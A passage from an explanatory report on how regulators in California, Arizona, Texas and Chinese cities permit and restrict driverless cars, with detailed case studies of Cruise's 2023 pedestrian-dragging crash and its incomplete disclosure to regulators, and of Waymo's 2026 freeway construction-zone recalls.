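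The approval was also a much larger step than any Waymo takes by itself. It covered counties from Sonoma to San Diego at once, while Waymo opens one city at a time, in stages. The permit sets an outer limit, but the company decides how fast to expand within it, and the evidence that the next city is ready still comes from the company's own process.

### Cutting permission back

Until 2026 the DMV's main sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023. The new rules let it restrict part of an operation instead. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the ODD by place, road type or weather, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

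The power to impose partial restrictions gives the regulator options similar to the operator's own. A department that can only suspend must either stop a service that mostly works or leave a known hazard on the road. A partial restriction suits a fault that occurs only in certain conditions, provided the DMV can define those conditions clearly. This is easy for freeways but harder for junctions where a police officer might direct traffic.

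Normally the DMV must give 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an *imminent hazard*, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The DMV used that ground when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime.

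The DMV can also immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall that concerns the driving system. Waymo's flood recall still had no final remedy in May 2026, so on a literal reading the DMV could have stopped every recalled car in California. Because the hazard arises in heavy rain, a weather restriction would have been more suitable than suspending them all.

City officials have one direct, temporary power. In an emergency they can send a geofencing message, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Since 1 July 2026 companies have also had to staff an emergency line and answer it within 30 seconds. These rules address the complaints from San Francisco about slow replies. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and a car stuck at a dead traffic light may be unable to follow it.

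### Arizona's written statements

Arizona requires no test miles and no safety case. Governor Doug Ducey's executive orders of 2015 and 2018 invited companies to test there, and the legislature put the approach into law in 2021 with House Bill 2813. A company makes two filings before its car drives without a person aboard.

In Arizona, the company gives the Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how police and fire crews should deal with the car. It also gives the Department of Transportation a written statement acknowledging that the car meets federal safety standards or has an exemption, can follow Arizona's traffic laws, and can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. Ordinary registration and insurance rules also apply.

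A company can charge passengers in Arizona under the permit that the state created for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. Waymo received one in early 2018 and Tesla in November 2025. Arizona wrote the permit's conditions for services with human drivers, so meeting them is little evidence of how well software drives.

Arizona can still withdraw permission quickly. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, Governor Ducey suspended the company's testing in the state within about a week. But Arizona's paperwork gave him little that could have revealed the weakness before the death, because a statement that a car can obey traffic law doesn't cover someone crossing where the software doesn't account for pedestrians.

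According to KEDT, Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 and now, under rules from 2026, requires companies to register with the state and make emergency plans with local police.

### Chinese cities and the empty seat

China's national rules set a minimum, and each city decides what to permit beyond it. Rules that three ministries issued in 2021 distinguish road testing from *demonstration*, in which the company carries passengers or goods on a trial basis. Before demonstration, a car needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated testing on the roads intended for it, without a traffic violation or a crash for which the test vehicle's side was responsible. The rules also provide for ending a trial after a crash that causes death or serious injury, if that side is responsible.

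Beijing moved staff out of the car in stages. In November 2021 it let Baidu and Pony.ai, two of China's largest robotaxi companies, charge for rides in a southern suburb with a safety driver behind the wheel. In April 2022 the companies could move the safety driver to the front passenger seat, and later to the back. In March 2023 the city allowed rides with no staff aboard and staff watching remotely, and that July it let companies charge for them.

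California has no permit for the passenger-seat stage. A person in the passenger seat can usually stop the car but can't steer it, so the stage tests whether stopping is enough when the software fails. It also shows how the car behaves with an empty driver's seat while someone is still in the car to help. But it offers less protection than having a person behind the wheel, because someone in the passenger seat can become just as bored and has fewer ways to intervene.

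Guangzhou had the highest mileage requirement for a taxi permit. In April 2022 the city gave Pony.ai a permit for 100 vehicles in its Nansha district. Pony.ai said that applicants needed at least 24 months of testing and a million kilometres, 200,000 of them in Guangzhou's test area, with no at-fault crashes. If the full million kilometres were free of such crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 per million miles. This is far stronger evidence than the national minimum of 1,000 kilometres, which, even if crash-free, would be compatible with an at-fault crash every 330 kilometres.

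In August 2022, Wuhan let Baidu run paid rides with no staff in the car, but limited the scale at first to five vehicles in an area of 13 square kilometres, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Shenzhen passed the first city law on self-driving cars, which took effect the same month. It confines cars without a driver to areas the city's traffic police designate, and makes the owner or manager responsible for violations. Guangzhou, Wuhan and Beijing followed with their own laws in early 2025.

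Guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 also require driverless taxi fleets to have at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. In the invented example of the San Francisco power cut, 800 cars sent 3,200 one-minute requests an hour, which would take about 53 people to answer. The Chinese ratio would provide about 267. Such a rule is expensive, and most of those people would have little to do on an ordinary day, but it directly limits the size of the fleet by the number of operators available to help.

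### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | Faults that recur every few thousand miles | Rare crashes and rare weather |
| Reports of takeovers and system failures | Breakdowns that a test driver noticed | Errors the driver also missed |
| Reports of hard braking | False alarms and late reactions | A car that never brakes |
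| Safety case | How the company handles hazards it knows about | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Company statement | Who accepts responsibility | How the car drives |
| Police notices | Violations that an officer saw | Everything else |

California's mileage requirement is the easiest to check but provides the weakest statistical evidence. Sidley notes that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash therefore doesn't distinguish a car that is as safe as a human driver from one that is much safer.

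The requirement makes more sense as a way to find common faults. A fault that occurs once in 17,000 miles has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles. For a change to an existing permit, 25,000 miles would give the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in about 8,000 miles. But the rules don't specify how many of those miles must be on the new type of road. At the merge rate in the earlier example, a company adding freeways would make about 625 merges if it drove all 25,000 miles there, but only about 60 if it drove a tenth of them there.

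The California DMV no longer collects disengagement reports, which in its view "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The criticism is fair, since a company with cautious drivers on hard streets would look worse than one with inattentive drivers on easy streets.

In their place, the company reports each takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. It can't leave one out even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. The change removes a lot of noise, but the reports now depend more on what counts as a malfunction. A learned controller can choose a dangerous path while every component works as designed. The definition includes degraded performance, so the DMV could read it to cover such errors, but the company first decides what to report.

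The company must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car brakes at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second. This definition has the advantage of leaving little room for judgement, but it can't detect when a car withholds hard braking that it needs, as the car in Tempe did.

The definition of a *vehicle immobilization* has a similar gap. It covers a driverless car stopped in a live lane only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely, so a car that blocks an ambulance for several minutes and then moves off doesn't count. During the San Francisco power cut, cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops, so only about 60 would have counted.

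None of these measures would easily have exposed the school-bus fault, because a car can pass a stopped bus slowly without crashing, braking hard or getting stuck. Police officers did see it. Arizona and Texas let police cite a driverless car's registered owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, but police in San Bruno, California, could only phone Waymo after one of its cars made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

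Since July 2026, a California officer can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a danger. The Teamsters union criticised the underlying law for providing a courtesy note where a human driver would get a ticket. That complaint about punishment is reasonable, but the notices should still be useful as evidence because they don't depend on the company noticing its own mistake.

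### Delay and paperwork

One objection to permits is that they slow a technology that may already be safer than human drivers. Covington advises companies to allow for regulatory lead time, since each of the seven changes requires more miles and documents. The rules give the DMV 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to list its deficiencies, but set no general deadline for the decision. An application that stays unresolved expires after a year.

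A large company can drive the required miles quickly. Fifty cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, cover 50,000 miles in about a week. A start-up with three cars driving at that rate needs four months for each stage, so the requirement burdens small firms most, and larger rivals may not object to that.

Trucks are the clearest example of delay. Aurora began regular driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025, when California still had no permit it could apply for. Under California's new rules, ten trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would need four months to cover the 500,000 miles for one stage. The years of exclusion therefore delayed truck companies far longer than the mileage requirement will. The rules were slow to pass because the DMV first proposed them in April 2025 and then revised them twice.

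The other objection is that regulators grant permits by reviewing documents, not how the cars drive. The DMV bases its decision on the information and certificates the company submits, and sees a description of the safety case without all the evidence behind it. Waymo held every permit it needed when its cars blocked San Francisco's streets in December 2025. That approval predates the safety-case requirement, but a safety case might not have helped, because Waymo could in good faith have described its cars' requests for confirmation at unlit traffic signals as a safeguard.

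A state driving test would not solve this, because an examiner who rode for 100 miles would have about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 miles, and almost none of seeing a citywide power cut. The documents also commit the company to particular claims. A company officer signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and misrepresenting safety information is grounds for immediate suspension. The DMV can compare the claims with later incidents and demand an explanation, if it has staff who can judge the answer. The rules let it consult outside experts on the safety case, which will probably matter more than how many elements the rules require.

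During the consultation, some companies objected that the safety-case requirement goes further than industry standards such as UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection. The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was pending in Congress when Sidley wrote in May 2026, would stop states from restricting automated driving systems in interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. If a manufacturer only has to show that the document exists, California would lose much of its power to judge its contents.

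## Cruise in San Francisco and the crash of October 2023

By 2023 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, had reached the last permit stage in California. In October one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Cruise then lost its driverless permits, 75 days after winning its largest approval. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash. Much of the detail is public because Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, though many of Exponent's pages are blacked out.

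### From thirty cars at night to the whole city

Cruise started a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022, after the CPUC granted it a permit in *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). The permit allowed 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, and not in heavy rain, fog or smoke. In December 2022 Cruise asked to widen these limits, according to the draft of the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*.

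City officials objected and asked the CPUC to set safety requirements first and let the service grow in increments, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Approval had seemed certain in May 2023, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*, but the commission delayed the vote twice because it wanted better data from Cruise and Waymo on cars that had stalled in traffic or driven into fire scenes. The CPUC (2023) approved both companies' requests on 10 August.

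The vote tripled the permitted hours for Cruise's paid rides and opened the rest of the city to them in a single step. Soon afterward, a Cruise car and a fire truck with its siren and lights on collided, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. Halving the fleet roughly halves the expected number of such crashes, but it doesn't change how each remaining car responds to fire trucks.

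Cruise still wanted to expand its San Francisco fleet when the crash happened on the night of 2 October. The DMV's director was due at the company's offices the next day to discuss the expansion.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Cruise car with no passenger and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove across the junction. A pedestrian had started across the far crosswalk against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, and its driver later fled. Police held that driver most at fault.

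Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's cameras and logs. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet short of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
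| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop | |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then need more than a second to stop. Only 2.9 seconds separated the two impacts.

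Software can respond much faster than that. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. The software therefore had about two seconds after the Nissan struck her to brake in time. Exponent still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, unless the blacked-out pages explain it. Philip Koopman, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), maintains that the car had several ways to avoid hitting her.

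### Why the car moved again

The car's software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately until they collided. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where other road users would go, and the model's predictions became consistent with a collision between the two. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path. It predicted that neither would, so the car kept going and sped up slightly.

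The software began to lose track of the pedestrian within a second of the Nissan's impact, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By then it had also detected that something occupied the space ahead, which made the car brake, but the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

The car detected the collision. To work out which side had been hit, the software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying face down, and the laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

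That error in her position determined what the car did next. Cruise's software ranked collisions by the likely severity of injury, based partly on the kind of object and the point of impact. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe and triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The software also lost track of what kind of object she was, but this made no difference because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

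Cruise's cars pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. This usually makes sense, because a car stopped in a live lane can be hit from behind and blocks traffic, and San Francisco officials had complained about stalled robotaxis for months. After a side scrape, a car can presumably pull over without harming the person it touched. The manoeuvre becomes dangerous only if the person is under the car, and the software had no rule to check for that first.

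The car was also already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the car as not yet having reached an acceptable place to stop. If the software had identified the side of the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Throughout the dragging, a camera on the left side of the car captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a failure in the car that required an immediate stop. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that this was fortunate, because the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while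 looking for a place to stop.

Exponent found no broken sensor, failed computer or software malfunction that contributed to the crash. The parts worked as Cruise had designed them. Only some of them were learned, and the choice between stopping and pulling over appears to have followed fixed rules. The danger arose when those rules relied on a track that the perception software had lost.

### What Cruise knew and what the regulators saw

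One contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. Remote staff in Arizona also received data from the car within seconds. In Cruise's interview notes, one of them recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps", although Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview that person to check. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman's longer analysis, notes that these contractors seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning.

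By 3:45 a.m. an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and had posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. Cruise then briefed government officials throughout the day with a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras. Its staff planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

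NHTSA was the first regulator to see the video, at 10:30 a.m. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and he stopped the video after the impact to take questions and didn't restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although notes from a preparatory meeting that morning had described the car's movement as the "biggest issue". Cruise sent the agency the complete video at 1:40 p.m. But it left the dragging out of its written crash reports of 3 and 10 October, and added it only on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

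At the DMV meeting an hour after NHTSA's, the video again froze or cut out. Most of the Cruise staff there recalled playing the full version, but DMV officials and one Cruise employee recalled that it ended before the car moved again. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

The afternoon meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials went differently because the connection worked. When a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, Cruise staff replayed the video as many as six times and confirmed that it had. Two of the four Cruise employees there were seeing the full video for the first time.

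Cruise gave journalists even less information, showing them a video that ended at the impact and telling them the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. It kept repeating that statement into the afternoon, hours after its leaders knew it was wrong. Forbes published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. In support of that finding, Cruise had given the full video to one regulator the same day. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its parent, and it interviewed no regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". Whether anyone meant to deceive regulators remains uncertain, but Cruise's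 staff had many chances that day to tell them about the dragging.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, citing this crash and three other incidents. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits indefinitely, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reports that Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

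The California DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation. It also treated Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over as a hazard, telling the company in its order that the omission had hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars. To get the permits back, Cruise would have to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and say why it had not shared the complete data at first.

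Cruise then paused its driverless service in every city. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems. Its first paid permit had covered 30 cars, but the recall extended beyond San Francisco and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of operation. The remedy was a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car still after the collision.

On 1 December the commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and on stops in a minimal risk condition. A judge at the commission refused Cruise's request for mediation and ordered the company to appear in February to answer questions about the offer.

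Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than paying that sum. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. General Motors left the robotaxi business in December 2024.

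### Cruise's defence of its safety record

Cruise pointed out that a hit-and-run driver had started the crash and that this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. The company had good reason to correct the early accounts, because the first press reports had blamed the Cruise car alone and the fire department's news release hadn't mentioned the Nissan.

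The mileage is weaker support than it appears. One injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles. The mileage is also Cruise's "total driving", which may include miles with a safety driver aboard. The injury count reflects how often the cars hit pedestrians, but it is almost no evidence about what the cars do afterwards, because Cruise had only one such case and the car responded wrongly.

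On 3 October, Cruise's safety engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a hotfix that would help the cars detect people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the overall safety record didn't justify grounding the cars. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on San Francisco's streets until the DMV suspended the permits three weeks later.

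Vogt was probably right that a repeat was unlikely in any given week. If the fleet drove 150,000 miles a week (an invented figure), it would have covered 450,000 in those three weeks. At one pedestrian injury per five million miles, the chance of another injury in that time would have been about 9%. At the upper end of the range above, it would have been about 39%. If another pedestrian had been injured, the car might have dragged that person too.

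As a cheaper alternative to grounding the fleet, Cruise could also have required its cars to stay still after any collision until a person had checked. That rule would not have needed better sensors or a new way to detect someone under the car, and the recall later introduced a similar one for this kind of crash.

### What silent running could have found

Shadow mode would almost certainly have missed the decision to pull over, because the software made that decision only after a collision. The human driver in a shadow-mode test would first have had to hit someone. At Cruise's own rate of pedestrian injuries, a million test miles would have had an 18% chance of including one, and the person would also have had to be lying where the scanners could barely detect them. In that case, the driver would have stayed stopped while the software chose to move, and the log would have recorded a revealing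 disagreement.

Other parts of the chain were easier to test in shadow mode. On every street, the software could have recorded whether it classified the current lane as an acceptable place to stop, and engineers could have compared those records with the actual road. This might have exposed the mislabelled lane edge without a collision. Engineers could also have searched the logs for moments, far more common than crashes, when two other road users were heading for each other and the human driver slowed down but the software did not.

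The failure to track someone close to the bumper is harder to find this way, because careful drivers don't let people get that close. A test track is better suited to finding it. Cruise's software sorted collisions into front, rear, left and right, so engineers could have laid a dummy on the ground at different angles and offsets, driven into it slowly, and let the software respond. A few dozen runs might well have produced an error. The software would have had to keep driving the car after the impact, because the failure came just after contact.

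### Whether slower growth would have helped

Slower growth would mostly have delayed the discovery of the fault. Thirty cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, cover 1.5 million miles a year. At one pedestrian injury per five million miles, that fleet would injure its first pedestrian after more than three years on average. A larger fleet would do so sooner, but with either fleet it takes roughly one injury to discover the fault, unless testing finds it first.

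The size of the fleet matters much more after the first injury, because a larger fleet drives more miles with the fault before the company acts. Growing the fleet in increments, as the city requested, would therefore have reduced the risk from Cruise's decision to keep driving, but it would not have prevented the first injury.

### Limits, remote staff and safety drivers

The hours in the original paid permit might not have prevented the crash. They began at 10 p.m., half an hour after the time of the crash, but they applied only to carrying passengers, and the car was empty. The other limits would not have helped. The car was doing about 19 mph, below the permit's limit of 30, and no list of operating conditions can rule out another driver knocking someone into the car's lane.

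A limit on the car's behaviour would have been more useful. Koopman argues that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Such collisions are so rare that this would hardly add to the remote staff's workload. Waiting for remote staff can block a city, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but those cars needed help with traffic signals, which they meet constantly. The rule would work only if the remote assistant had a clear view under the car and the software recognised that it might have hit a person. Cruise's software already met the second condition, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

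Koopman also argues that Cruise should have kept safety drivers aboard while the technology was still developing. A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent judged that an alert driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The car began to move again 1.83 seconds after the impact, and Exponent puts a typical response to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. A driver would have had little time to prevent the movement, but a slightly late response could still have cut it short. Boredom would have been less of a problem than it was in Tempe, because a collision gets a driver's attention.

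### What depended on Cruise's candour

Shadow mode, staged rollout and operating limits all depend on someone learning from each failure. Cruise's engineers knew about the dragging within about six hours, but the DMV, which had to decide whether the fleet could grow, heard about it from another agency. In mid-October, before the suspension, Cruise was still discussing its expansion plans with the DMV, and an official said the department wanted to close the crash investigation first. Without the other agency's information, the DMV might have approved the next expansion based on an account of the crash that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging.

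In an article for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), the writer objects to Cruise's talk of rebuilding trust because being trusted is different from being trustworthy. The writer also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, which is a reason to make its redacted pages public.

A regulator can depend less on what a company chooses to mention if it requires the complete recording within hours of any injury. The car's system marked the crash video as high priority, and the video was ready at 2:14 a.m., although nobody at Cruise was notified until 6:28. NHTSA's experience suggests that such a rule would work. Its officials left the briefing on 3 October without knowing about the dragging, then found it in the video that Cruise sent that afternoon.

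## Withdrawing permission after failures on freeways

After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise kept its fleet driving until the California DMV stopped it. Waymo reacted faster when its cars began to fail on freeways, which it had opened to public riders in November 2025. During 2026 it took the cars off freeways, installed a fix and resumed freeway service, but the cars then made much the same mistake again. Most of the failures involved a ramp or lane that road crews had closed.

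| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed ramps or lanes | What changed on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving, then eased the limits |
| 18 May | Seven, in the Bay Area | Waymo stopped the next day, updated its software and began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo narrowed its limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three | California barred the cars on 11 November, and Waymo halted freeway service everywhere |

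### Two ways into a construction zone

The Phoenix cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures. The filing doesn't give the date the restrictions ended, but Waymo's cars were on Bay Area freeways on 18 May.

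The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway when they drove between cones into the coned-off lane next to them. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better handling of ramp signs would have done little to fix either problem.

The second cause can make the software judge a closed lane to be the safest place to go. Suppose a truck drifts towards the car from the left while cones close off the lane on the right. Federal guidance lets crews set cones up to 130 feet apart along a 65 mph closure, about eight car lengths, so a car fits between them easily. If the software treats the truck as a serious hazard and the cones as a minor one, it will steer into the closed lane, where there may be workers further on.

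The filing doesn't describe the manoeuvres in that much detail, but one passenger's account is consistent with this. Elliot Slade said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post in which Slade wrote that the car also swerved around huge trucks.

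### The June fix and the return

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without anyone aboard. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists a restriction on freeway driving as the interim repair while Waymo worked on its software. The interim repair in the flood recall was also a change to the scope of operation.

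The final remedy included better information about planned closures, which was supposed to keep cars away from them. If a car met a closure anyway, the new software was supposed to recognise it more reliably and rank it above other freeway hazards. The remedy also needed to cover cars already inside a construction zone, since no set of precautions will keep every car out. A car that detected it might be in one would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles, and remote staff could do more to help it.

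Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Freeway rides reopened to the public in Phoenix on 29 July, and KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) also lists San Francisco and Los Angeles. The gap of nearly five weeks would fit the employee-only stage that Waymo uses in new cities, though the filing doesn't identify who was aboard. By November, Waymo offered freeway rides in those three cities, Miami and Austin, out of 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

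### The relapse

Waymo's second closed-lane recall (26E086) covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operations to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off stretches three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

The published count starts in October, so it is unclear how well the fix worked before then. At the rate of eight incidents in 37 days, Waymo would have had about 14 between 29 July, when public riders returned, and the end of September. If there were none, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and something else probably changed, such as the number of freeway miles, the amount of roadwork or the software.

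Waymo's fleet had changed between the two recalls. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations. This suggests Waymo had started to clear the newer system for freeways while it was still gathering a record of how the older one drove with the fix.

A separate incident involved a *traffic break*, in which police slow or hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that a patrol car zigzags across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that a Waymo tried to overtake officers who were doing this on 6 November. They were holding traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could remove debris. The California Highway Patrol said in Freedom Bunker's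 *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November the California DMV used its new power to restrict part of an operation and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its order cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. SlashGear dates a Route 101 entry to 5 November, which would put it among the eight incidents, but Infobae reports that three cars entered on 9 November. If the Burlingame cars entered on 9 November, the DMV acted two days after the narrower limits failed.

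The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets "to evaluate our performance", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo to stop driving on California freeways following DMV order*. Waymo filed the recall two days after the order became public, without a finished remedy, and Rivers reported on 30 November that it was still working on one. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

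### Why narrower limits were not enough

An operator needs only a map to keep a car off every freeway, but to keep it out of closed lanes, the operator must know which lanes are closed when the car arrives. Public accounts of the 6 November change don't describe the new limits, but limits that still allowed freeway driving could only be as good as Waymo's information about closures.

Road agencies can supply much of that information for planned work. But a crew may start early or finish late, and a paving crew moves along the road overnight. After a crash, police can close a lane within minutes, and a traffic break closes a moving stretch of road that no list could include. California's two-minute limit for relaying an official's request to avoid an area doesn't help much, because some traffic breaks may be nearly over by then.

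A simple formula separates what the limits can change from what they can't:

*entries = closures on the fleet's routes × share not avoided × chance that a car enters one it meets*

Suppose the fleet's routes include 500 closures a night and a list lets the dispatcher avoid 90% of them. The cars still meet 50. If they enter one in 500 of those, a car will enter a closed lane every ten nights on average. A longer list reduces the number of closures the cars meet, but only better driving software reduces the fraction of those they enter.

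The two terms are probably also linked. A planned closure usually has advance signs, a lighted arrow and a long line of cones, while an officer at a crash may have only a few flares. The closures missing from the list are probably also the hardest to recognise, so a list that covers 90% of closures will prevent less than 90% of entries into closures. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulator, where the crashes that remained after extra training were harder for the safety monitor to prevent.

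Judging by Waymo's numbers, the new limits probably removed much less than that. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. If the limits had prevented nine-tenths of them, the chance of any incident in the next three days would have been about 6%, or lower if several of the eight cars had entered the same closure. The sample is too small to measure how much the limits helped.

Remote staff can't make up for a closure missing from the list. The journalist Andrew Hawkins pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds, so it may already be among the workers when someone answers. Slowing down while it waits creates a risk from the traffic behind. Remote help is more useful for getting a car out of a closed lane after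 it has stopped. It also depends on the car requesting it, which won't happen if the car hasn't detected the closure.

It is harder to say whether Waymo should have stopped freeway driving altogether on 6 November. In May it had done so a day after seven entries. In November it had slightly more entries and evidence that its fix was incomplete, yet it only narrowed its operating limits. In its favour, the autumn entries were spread over five weeks, and the narrower limits kept a useful service running for most riders. But the remaining risk fell mainly on road workers, who had not chosen to ride and could do little to protect themselves.

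### No collisions and no injuries

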